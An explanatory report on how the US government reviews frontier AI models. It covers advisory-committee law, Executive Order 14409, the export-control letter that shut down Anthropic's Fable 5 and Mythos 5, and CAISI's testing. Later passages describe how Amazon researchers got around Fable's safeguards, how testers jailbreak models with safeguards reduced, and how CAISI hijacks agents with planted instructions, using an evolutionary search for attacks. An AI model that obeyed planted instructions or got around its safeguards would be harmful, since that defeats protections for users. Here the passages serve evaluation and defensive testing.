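# How governments set up bodies to review frontier AI models, and what authority those bodies have

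## Where a review body's authority comes from

Governments in the United States, Britain, the European Union and China have begun to examine frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A pre-release review is an examination done by or for a government before the developer makes the model available to outsiders. A review body is any group that carries out reviews, whether it is called an institute, office, panel, commission, task force or something else. The name doesn't reliably indicate what the group can do. An advisory body's findings bind no one, while a deciding body's findings themselves permit, restrict or forbid something. Whether a body is advisory or deciding depends mostly on the document that created it.

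### The working group proposed in May 2026

On May 4, 2026, the New York Times reported that the White House was considering an executive order to create an AI working group of technology executives and government officials. According to the article, the group would examine ways to oversee new models, including a formal government review. The White House was responding to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had announced in April but declined to release to the public because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. White House officials had already described some of their plans to executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

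Much of the plan was unsettled. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them. Two days later Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, described a far stronger review in Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026), with models released only after "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Officials also hadn't decided which agencies would do the reviewing. Some wanted to give the job to three security offices: the director of national intelligence, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cyber director's office in the White House. Another candidate was the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, which became CAISSI in autumn 2026), which tests models that companies share voluntarily. The executives in the working group would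 help design the review of their own products. Sources in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) said that specific proposals kept changing, and that national security staff worried about a major cyberattack while economic staff worried about slowing deployment.

Setting up a review body means deciding who founds it and by what instrument, who sits on it, what it may see, how it reaches a finding, and what that finding obliges anyone to do.

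### Founding instruments

A founding instrument is the statute, executive order, memorandum, charter or agreement that creates a body. A statute is the most powerful of these because Congress can use one to give a body power over private companies, fund it, set its membership and protect it from a president who opposes it.

Congress often creates an office without giving it much binding power. In 2021 it created the Senate-confirmed post of national cyber director and gave it a long list of duties, but Lawfare's *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight* explains that nearly all of them involve advising and coordinating. The director can recommend changes to agencies' cybersecurity budgets but cannot force an agency to make them. The president can add to the role, because federal law lets a president delegate presidential powers to agency heads and Senate-confirmed officials, though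 not to ordinary White House aides. The choice of who leads a review body therefore partly determines which powers a president could later delegate to it.

An executive order is quicker to issue than a statute, but its authority is weaker. It has the force of law only if it rests on a power the president already holds, whether from the Constitution or from Congress. Directing the executive branch is one such power, so a president can order the NSA to build a test or the Treasury to convene a group by a certain date. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, consists largely of such instructions, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists several that fell due within 30 days.

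The president's authority over federal agencies does not extend to private companies, so an order can oblige a developer to hand over a model or a test result only by invoking a statute in which Congress granted that power. President Biden's 2023 order required AI developers to submit the results of their internal safety tests, relying on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute on industrial supply. Executive Order 14409 relies on voluntary cooperation instead. It expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, as the law firm Mayer Brown notes in *President Trump signs executive order on advanced AI innovation and security* (2026).

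An executive order is also limited by money. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* points out that an order cannot draw more from the Treasury than Congress has appropriated. A body that exists only by order therefore has to use its parent agencies' existing funds and staff. It can also be abolished quickly, because a later president can generally revoke the order, and Congress can nullify it if it rests on delegated power, according to the Service's *Executive Orders*. Trump swiftly rolled back Biden's reporting process after returning to office.

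Presidential memoranda differ from executive orders mainly in their title. In January 2001, President George W. Bush used a memorandum to set up the energy policy group that was later at issue in the leading court case on advisory bodies.

A charter is mainly an internal document. It records a body's mission, members and reporting line, and it cannot confer a power that its author lacks. The charter of the White House's Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, whose members represented several departments, allowed the committee to take advice from private-sector groups. The charter did not specify whether the public could take part, and EPIC (2018), a privacy organization, filed a records request to find out.

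When a review body's authority comes from an agreement with a company, it depends on that company's consent. In the week of the working-group report, Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to new models for national security testing, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to test new AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. This required no legislation, but an agreement covers only the companies that sign it, and a developer with something to hide has the least reason to sign.

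### Five levels of authority

Review bodies differ in how much their findings count for, and it helps to separate five steps, from weakest to strongest:

1. Being consulted: under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" (those past a classified threshold of cyber capability) after consulting other national security officials.
2. Advising: the national cyber director recommends budget changes that agencies are free to ignore.
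3. Advising with a duty to respond: under the United States Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023), when a presidential advisory committee submits a public report, the president or a delegate must tell Congress within a year what action they propose or why they propose none.
4. Making a finding with legal effect: in March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which effectively blacklisted the company, as recounted in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).
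5. Approving or blocking: a company cannot market a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it.

Review bodies do not always fit a single level of authority. The NSA director's designation has the form of a legal finding, but the framework attached to it is voluntary, so a developer whose model qualifies does not have to do anything. The duty to respond is also weaker than it sounds. The president must give an explanation to Congress but not to the committee, and a one-year deadline is long when developers replace their leading models every few months.

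### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

The May proposal would have put company executives and officials in the same group, a mix that makes the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) relevant in the United States. Congress passed the act in 1972, after a House committee found that advisory groups had multiplied without any overall policy. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, counted 1,021 committees under the act in fiscal year 2023. Statutes required 58% of them, and presidential directives required 3%.

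The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) applies when the president or an agency establishes or "utilizes" a group to obtain advice and at least one member is not a full-time or permanent part-time federal employee. The group's name doesn't matter, because the definition covers committees, boards, task forces and any "other similar group". A group is "utilized" only if the executive branch actually manages or controls it. Federal rules also exclude gatherings where people give individual advice or simply exchange facts. The White House's meetings with the three AI companies in late April probably qualified for this exclusion.

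The Energy Department tested the limits of the exception for exchanging facts in 2025, when Energy Secretary Chris Wright assembled five outside skeptics of mainstream climate science as a "Climate Working Group". The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then relied on their report when it proposed to rescind its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. Two advocacy groups sued. The docket in Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* (2025) shows that a federal court in Massachusetts rejected the government's defense within weeks. The court found that one round of feedback on a draft was not an exchange of facts and that the report was plainly advice. In January 2026 it entered judgment that FACA had applied all along. By then the government had disclosed the group's records, and the court treated that as a sufficient remedy. The EPA had already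 used the report months earlier, so the group had served its purpose even though the government lost in court.

Once the act applies, Congress, the president, or an agency head must establish the committee. An agency head who does so must consult the General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees FACA, and publish a notice that the committee is in the public interest. The committee may not meet or take any action until its charter is on file. The charter must state the committee's objectives, the official it reports to, its estimated costs and its duties, and if any duty goes beyond advice, it must specify the authority for that duty. Unless a statute or presidential directive provides otherwise, committees only advise, and the president or a federal officer makes every decision.

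Membership must be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented, given the committee's functions. Courts have interpreted this requirement loosely. In July 2026 a federal judge in New York, John Cronan, dismissed a challenge to President Trump's Religious Liberty Commission, whose members were almost all conservative Christians. His opinion, quoted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Rejects Lawsuit Alleging Religious Liberty Commission Isn't "Fairly Balanced"* (2026), lets courts intervene only in "extreme cases", such as when an agency announces that it will exclude every view except one. He found that even if nine voting members shared a single outlook, the other four provided enough balance. Cronan also judged balance by the purpose stated in the founding order, reasoning that a committee to combat climate change need not include people who deny it. By that reasoning, a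 president who creates a group to speed up AI deployment would not have to appoint anyone who wants to slow it down.

The committee must also announce its meetings in the Federal Register, let the public attend and file statements, keep detailed minutes, and make its working papers and drafts available, subject to the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. A federal official has to chair or attend every meeting and may adjourn it. The president or the agency head can close part of a meeting by giving written reasons, such as the need to protect classified information or trade secrets. A committee on unreleased AI models could therefore probably do much of its business in private, but it would still have to publish a summary of its activities at least once a year. A committee created by the president or an agency ends after two years unless renewed.

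Congress exempted committees of the Central Intelligence Agency and the Federal Reserve from these requirements. Committees of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence are also exempt when the director determines that national security prevents compliance. These exemptions do not cover the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. A panel of AI executives could therefore advise the director of national intelligence in secret after a written determination, while the same panel at the Commerce Department would need a charter and public notice.

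FACA's most important exemption is broader and covers any group made up wholly of full-time or permanent part-time federal officers or employees. Calling the members federal employees does not always exempt a group. Congress gave that label to all 15 members of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body it created in 2018. The commission met in private, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued. In 2020, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that FACA applied to the commission (*Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*).

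### The "vote or veto" test

FACA does not define who counts as a committee member, and this became an important question in a lawsuit over Bush's energy policy group. Bush appointed Vice President Dick Cheney as chairman and named only federal officials as members. Judicial Watch and the Sierra Club sued for the group's documents, alleging that energy executives had participated so fully that they were de facto members. Their argument drew on a 1993 decision by the appeals court that later heard the case.

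The full D.C. Circuit held in *In re Cheney* (2005) that a presidential committee consists wholly of officials if the president has given nobody else a vote or, where the committee works by consensus, a veto. Influencing the committee does not make an outsider a member. The court compared outside experts to the aides who accompany members of Congress to hearings. Those aides may sway the result, but they are not members of the committee. Meetings between industry and the staff of Cheney's energy policy group also fell outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act, because the staff were collecting individual views and did not try to reach a joint recommendation.

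The judges relied mainly on the separation of powers. They reasoned that a president needs confidential advice from inside and outside the government, and that a looser test would let private litigants pry into it. They said a president can either appoint outsiders and accept FACA's rules, or appoint only officials and keep the committee's internal communications confidential.

The FindLaw commentary *The decision dismissing the lawsuit against Vice President Dick Cheney* lists at least six troubling aspects of the ruling, beginning with its tension with Supreme Court cases. The practical objection is that company executives could attend every session and supply most of the ideas for a report, and the public would have no right to the minutes as long as only officials approved the report. The court openly accepted this consequence. But its holding concerns committees within the Executive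 Office of the President, and the court relied on the president's constitutional position to read the act so strictly, so an agency that ran a similar group from the Commerce Department would have a weaker claim to the same treatment.

Under this test, whether FACA applied to the working group of May 2026 depends on whether the executives were to be full members with a vote on the recommended review process, which the news reports did not cover. If they were, FACA would have required a charter before the first meeting, public notice, minutes and access to records. After the Religious Liberty Commission case, the balance requirement would have been the White House's smallest concern. If the executives were only to attend and comment while officials decided, the group would have been exempt.

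By May 21 the draft order had changed to describe a coalition of national security and civilian agencies that would review models, Wendler, Nickel and colleagues (2026) reported in *Trump’s big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*. A coalition of agencies is outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA). The question of whether FACA applies arose again in October with the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes two people on it as "external participants": David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Under *In re Cheney*, their participation does not bring the task force under FACA provided that neither has a vote or a veto.

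### Advice and decisions in court

A body's level of authority also determines whether anyone can challenge its findings in court. Most suits against federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which allows review of "final agency action". Since *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court has treated an action as final only if it ends the agency's deliberations and has legal consequences. Advice usually meets neither condition, because the official who receives it can still reject it, and nobody's rights or duties change until that official acts. A company that objects to the advice has to wait for the official's decision and challenge that instead.

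A court must also decide first whether the body is an "agency", because the APA permits suits only against agencies. Many advisory bodies are not agencies in the APA's sense, and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was one of these. Judge Trevor McFadden, who heard EPIC's case, looked for "substantial independent authority". Earlier decisions had treated investigative power and the authority to make final and binding decisions as signs of it. In a 1974 case, outside panels had reviewed grant applications for the National Institute of Mental Health. The institute might rely heavily on their expert views, but it made the binding decision, so the panels were not agencies. A later decision denied agency status even to the National Academy of Sciences, which apparently could veto an EPA suspension of car emission standards, because one isolated power did not put the academy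 at the center of administrative authority.

Investigative power can affect whether a court treats a review body as an agency. In 1971 the D.C. Circuit treated a White House science office as an agency partly because it evaluated federal programs using some of Congress's own power to investigate. An AI review body that could compel developers to hand over models or internal test results might therefore face suits under the Administrative Procedure Act even if its reports were not binding, though a body that relied on voluntary access probably would not.

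Courts can still enforce the procedures that advisory bodies must follow. McFadden dismissed EPIC's claims under the APA but ruled for it on FACA. EPIC had brought the FACA claim through a separate statute that lets courts order officials to perform a clear legal duty. The commission then filed a charter with Congress and the GSA, FedScoop reported. The case did not address the substance of the commission's recommendations. Even this procedural route is uncertain. ACUS's *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a guide from the federal agency that studies administrative procedure, calls it an open question whether FACA itself gives private parties a right to sue.

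After a voluntary pre-release review, a developer that got a damning report from CAISI would struggle to find anything a court could set aside, as would a citizen who thought CAISI had missed a danger. The Pentagon's finding against Anthropic was different because it cost the company government business, and Anthropic sued.

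## The United States' pre-release review under Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created the main American process for reviewing frontier models before release. Section 3, which covers these models, is only about 300 words long and leaves most of the design of the process to officials. They completed a framework in August 2026 but did not publish it. By then the Commerce Department had used a separate law to make Anthropic withdraw two released models.

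### Who runs the review

Three cabinet departments lead the work: the Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the director of the NSA), and Homeland Security (acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA). The order gave them 60 days to build the process. They had to consult the White House chief of staff (acting through the national cyber director), the president's science adviser, and the secretary of commerce (acting through the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST), but could overrule any of them. CAISI, which already tested unreleased models, is part of NIST, so it had only an indirect say in the new review.

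The lead departments had to develop a classified benchmark to test models' cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the national cyber director, the science adviser, the CISA director and, where appropriate, other defense officials. Commerce is not among those listed. The order's wording leaves unclear whether the NSA director determines the threshold, which individual models qualify, or both, but the law firm Arnold & Porter, in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), reads it as giving the NSA the final say over which models qualify. Because the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

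The NSA also has its own reasons to want these models. On June 5 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which tells national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff. According to the Congressional Research Service, it also directs the NSA and the heads of defense, energy and intelligence to help companies secure data centers and AI technologies, possibly through joint testing. The NSA therefore has a second way to get access to developers' models, and it may hesitate to antagonize a company whose product its analysts want.

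Section 3 ends with a clause against mandatory licensing or preclearance for the development, publication or release of models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 to forbid a launch or to punish a company that skipped the review. According to Just Security, courts would quickly have stopped a permit system even without this clause, because the order invokes no statute to support one.

The clause covers only powers that someone might claim under section 3. Section 5 preserves the authority that other laws give federal agencies. Departments with statutory power over exports or government contracts therefore kept it, and Commerce used such power ten days after Trump signed the order.

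### A model's path through the review

If a model in training turns out to be unusually good at finding security flaws, its developer may ask the government whether the model counts as a covered frontier model. The developer may also say nothing, in which case the order gives officials no power to demand access. The developer might not know how close its model is to the threshold, because the benchmark is secret and officials share their assessments only "as appropriate". The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part or officials draw the criteria too narrowly.

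If the company asks, the government runs the benchmark and the NSA director decides. The order sets no deadline for the decision and does not mention an appeal. A company that disliked the result could then leave the process and launch the model anyway.

A company that stays in the review gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The order does not prevent a company from offering only a week. The government must protect the company's confidential information and intellectual property and guard against leaks by insiders. According to the Congressional Research Service, participants may face probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Federal systems that hold such details from several developers would also be an attractive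 target for hackers.

The trusted partners are organizations that get the model early so they can find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have an equally good tool. Early access is intended for critical infrastructure, including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The company and the government "collaborate" to choose the partners. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out that the order contains no selection criteria. The order also does not say who prevails if the two sides disagree. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, worried that officials could use the selection against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A bank that officials kept off the list would be less prepared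 than its competitors when the model came out.

The order sets no minimum interval between giving the model to partners and releasing it to the public. It also does not provide for a pass-or-fail decision, a written report or a duty to respond. If reviewers found that the model could break into power grids, they could warn the company and ask it to wait, but section 3 would give them no power to make it wait.

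### From 90 days to 30

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on May 21. The White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some company executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) attributes the cancellation largely to a call from David Sacks, who relayed industry fears that a voluntary review would become a licensing system and help China catch up. Trump said he did not want to get in the way of the American lead. Politico also reported that top chief executives could not attend and would have sent subordinates, according to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*.

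The draft that Gizmodo published already contained the clause against mandatory licensing, word for word. Even so, Sacks told a senior official he worried that the reviews might become mandatory one day, Tech Policy Press reported. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives, by contrast, urged Trump to require testing of advanced models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly belonged to a faction that took the risks seriously and wanted the order signed. Chief of staff Susie Wiles played down Kevin Hassett's comparison with drug approval.

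The companies also disagreed with one another. Some industry officials wanted to cut the government's access from 90 days to 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR. In a paper published around the time of the signing, OpenAI instead called for mandatory pre-release testing by CAISI. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* points out that mandatory testing would favor large, well-funded companies and could shut cheaper Chinese models out of the American market.

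A 90-day window would have put a participating company at a disadvantage, since it would release its models later than a rival that did not take part. It might also have overwhelmed the reviewers. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, noted that developers had recently released six models within three months. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the security benefits outweighed these drawbacks.

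Trump signed the order privately on June 2 with two notable changes from the draft. The final text cut the government's maximum access to each model from 90 days to 30 and added the Commerce Department to the offices consulted. The second change is minor because the draft already had officials consult the director of NIST, which is part of Commerce, and the final text only routes that consultation through the secretary. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, concluded that Sacks had won the battle over delay but "lost the war". He is right about the structure, which barely changed, but the cut in access time was substantial.

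### The unpublished framework

The framework was due on August 1. On August 3, a White House official said it had been ready on time, but the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, White House staff went through it with a small number of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to the AI Now Institute. The administration told the companies that it would not release the document.

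Most of what outsiders know comes from Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, which relies on people briefed on those meetings. The framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". This definition may be broader than the order's because a national security risk need not involve hacking, though it is also narrower in that it excludes open models, which anyone can download and run.

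The exclusion of open models is hard to justify on security grounds. A check before release matters more for open models because nobody can recall them once people have downloaded them, whereas a developer can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did in June. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, observes that the exclusion also seems to leave out the models that worry Washington most, those of the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A voluntary American review would have had little influence over those companies anyway. American developers of open models complain instead that customers may come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

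During the 30 days, submitted models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of everyone who accesses them. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" but did not specify whose employees. Nolan took this to mean the developer's own staff, though it could also mean government employees. If Nolan is right, the framework would restrict a company's internal use of an unreleased model, which many earlier proposals for AI oversight did not address.

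Officials from several offices carry out the review. They encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the planned release version. Reviewers will therefore see roughly what the public will get, but companies will have little time to fix any problems the reviewers find.

The secrecy drew criticism from people who otherwise disagree about regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favors enforceable federal rules, said that a rulebook for protecting the public cannot work if only technology companies have read it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wants lighter rules, predicted something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than President Biden's approach. Representative Lori Trahan objected to burying oversight in the national security agencies; she co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, which would put it under civilian leadership. The secrecy may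 also keep out companies that were not briefed, because they know too little about what they would be joining, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

The government has reasonable security grounds for keeping parts of the process secret. Only a few companies have models that can quickly find and exploit software flaws, and they restrict who may use them. Arnold & Porter expects less restricted systems to catch up, so the government benefits from seeing these capabilities early and repairing vulnerable systems before that happens. Publishing the benchmark could reveal to foreign intelligence services which attacks the NSA tests for and let a developer tune a model to score just below the threshold. Companies would also be reluctant to hand over trade secrets without confidentiality.

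These reasons justify hiding the tests and their results. They are much weaker reasons to hide the procedural rules, such as which offices review a model, how they choose trusted partners and what a company can do if it disagrees. Officials could publish those rules without revealing anything about a model's capabilities. According to Semafor, officials even told companies they planned a public event to promote the framework.

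CBS News reported on September 10 that the framework was still unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported the same on October 13. Conner also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would affect Britain, whose AI Security Institute helped test Anthropic's safeguards before the launch in June.

### The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic

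On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive cybersecurity. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had also notified officials of the launch several times and that they had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

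Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with the administration on June 11. The next day officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both versions, citing a "national security threat" that it did not describe. Anthropic left them up, and a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m.

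The document was an "is-informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell a particular company that it needs a license for certain exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

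People involved have given different reasons for the letter:

- **The security bypass.** Administration officials pointed to Amazon's report, in which Fable had identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed the report, also thought the government had overreacted.
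- **Chinese access.** Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) linked the restrictions to suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos 5. The White House had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier after learning that a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off that customer, a global telecom company, without needing a threat. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the White House had raised Chinese access in its conversations with the company, Fortune (2026) reported.
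- **Anthropic's conduct.** Officials complained to Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order and had dismissed Amazon's findings. Sacks said the government acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic refused to fix or pull the model, according to the Miami Herald. The source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the issue.
- **Hostility to the company.** Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already declared a supply chain risk. A White House official called the Pentagon dispute unrelated, and another official said that no other company's model had passed the bar set by Mythos.

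Amazon's report is the best-documented trigger, since the calls, the demand and the letter all followed within about a day. But it does not explain why the letter covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to selected partners. Concern about Chinese access better explains why that model was included. The complaint about honoring the executive order is the weakest explanation, because the framework did not exist yet and the order did not require anyone to join it.

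On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption let Anthropic restore the model to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flagged more harmless requests. Anthropic said that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for government research.

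### What "voluntary" means

The administration had influenced releases before the order existed. On April 30 it blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing, according to the law firm Jones Walker. After the Fable shutdown, other developers had more reason to take such requests seriously. On June 26 OpenAI said it would release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had previewed the model to officials and was limiting the release at their request. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes this as a response to pressure from the administration. OpenAI called it a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. The release followed much of the procedure in section 3, five weeks before the framework was due.

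Critics say the arrangement amounts to licensing. In late June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cited the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof that the order had created an involuntary approval system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached a similar conclusion in August. An administration official had given them good evidence by telling Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration. This is hard to reconcile with section 3's clause against preclearance. Arnold & Porter had noted in early June that the order mentions no consequences for companies that don't participate, which left agencies room to create incentives.

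The arrangement gives developers less assurance than licensing, under which a company with a license ordinarily knows that it may proceed. Anthropic had let the government test Fable's safeguards and had heard no objection, yet it lost the right to serve foreign users three days after launch. The order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so completing the 30-day review would not protect a model from a later letter. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

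The government's power is also more limited than the word "licensing" suggests. Anthropic refused the request to withdraw Fable, and officials then had to find a law that let them act. The law they chose restricts foreigners' access, so a company that could reliably verify its users' nationality might have kept serving Americans.

It is uncertain whether export law reaches even that far. Lutnick's letter relied on a power to control emerging technologies and on a rule, tied to particular countries such as China and Russia, against exports that might help foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a license for every foreign person. Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology or source code, is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give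 Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the department may not already have it.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's statutory authority. If courts accept Commerce's reading of its authority, the department could send a similar letter to any American developer whose hosted model has foreign users. If they reject it, a developer that declines a voluntary review would face less risk under export law but could still lose government contracts.

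## Government testing institutes in the United States and Britain

The United States and Britain each have a small technical office that does much of the government's testing of unreleased models. The American office is CAISI, and the British one is the AI Security Institute. Neither can compel a developer to hand over a model. Executive Order 14409 gave CAISI only indirect influence over the new review.

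### How CAISI gets access to models

CAISI began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up within NIST after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. No statute created it, so each administration could reshape it without Congress's approval. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but kept the institute, and that June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into CAISI. NIST (2025) described the new center as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI. Lutnick presented the change as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The center nevertheless kept testing for much the same cyber, biological and chemical risks. In autumn 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and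 Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI".

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first developer agreements, each a memorandum of understanding, in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says that the institute would receive major new models from both companies before and after public release, and planned to suggest safety improvements in collaboration with the British institute. The memoranda are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). In May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and announced that it had renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Tom's Hardware counted all five major American labs as participants, leaving out Meta.

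In a March presentation, NIST (2026) summarized the terms of the memoranda. CAISI gets privileged access to models before and after deployment. It shares its results confidentially so that developers can improve their safeguards and CAISI can improve its tests. Developers also waive their terms of service so that CAISI's staff may "jailbreak" a model, meaning bypass its safeguards. An ordinary customer who tried this could lose their account.

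Developers also frequently give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Safeguards can hide what a model is able to do. If the public version refuses to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), the tester learns that the refusal worked but not how well the model can write exploits. Someone may later find a way around the refusal, and the damage they could do then depends on that ability. Testers need the safeguards off to measure it, but they also need the public version to find out how hard the safeguards are to get around.

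A developer can refuse to cooperate with testing at almost any stage. No law requires it to sign an agreement, and if it has signed a nonbinding memorandum, it can still withhold a particular model or decline to provide a version without safeguards. It can also hand the model over too late for testers to finish before the launch, or make no changes in response to CAISI's findings, because the agreements are aimed only at "voluntary product improvements". The government did not disclose the details of the May agreements, so outsiders cannot tell whether developers must give testers a minimum amount of time.

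Developers seem to value testing by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). When CAISI's future looked doubtful in June 2026, OpenAI and other companies talked to administration officials about preserving its power, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told reporters that the center was capable of sophisticated testing. The companies may also have been concerned that security agencies would do the testing instead and might slow the release of models they judged risky.

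### What the tests measure

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased state-of-the-art models. NIST did not say how many of the evaluations took place before a model's release.

Some of CAISI's tests measure general skill at software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, while others measure whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical or biological weapons. CAISI also tests how easily an attacker can hijack an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a user's behalf) by planting instructions in the material it reads. For these tests, CAISI's staff built a replica of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. They also wrote a program that uses an evolutionary method to search for the most effective attacks, so that they can compare how much effort it takes to attack different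 models successfully.

A joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows in detail how the American and British institutes measure hacking ability. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests:

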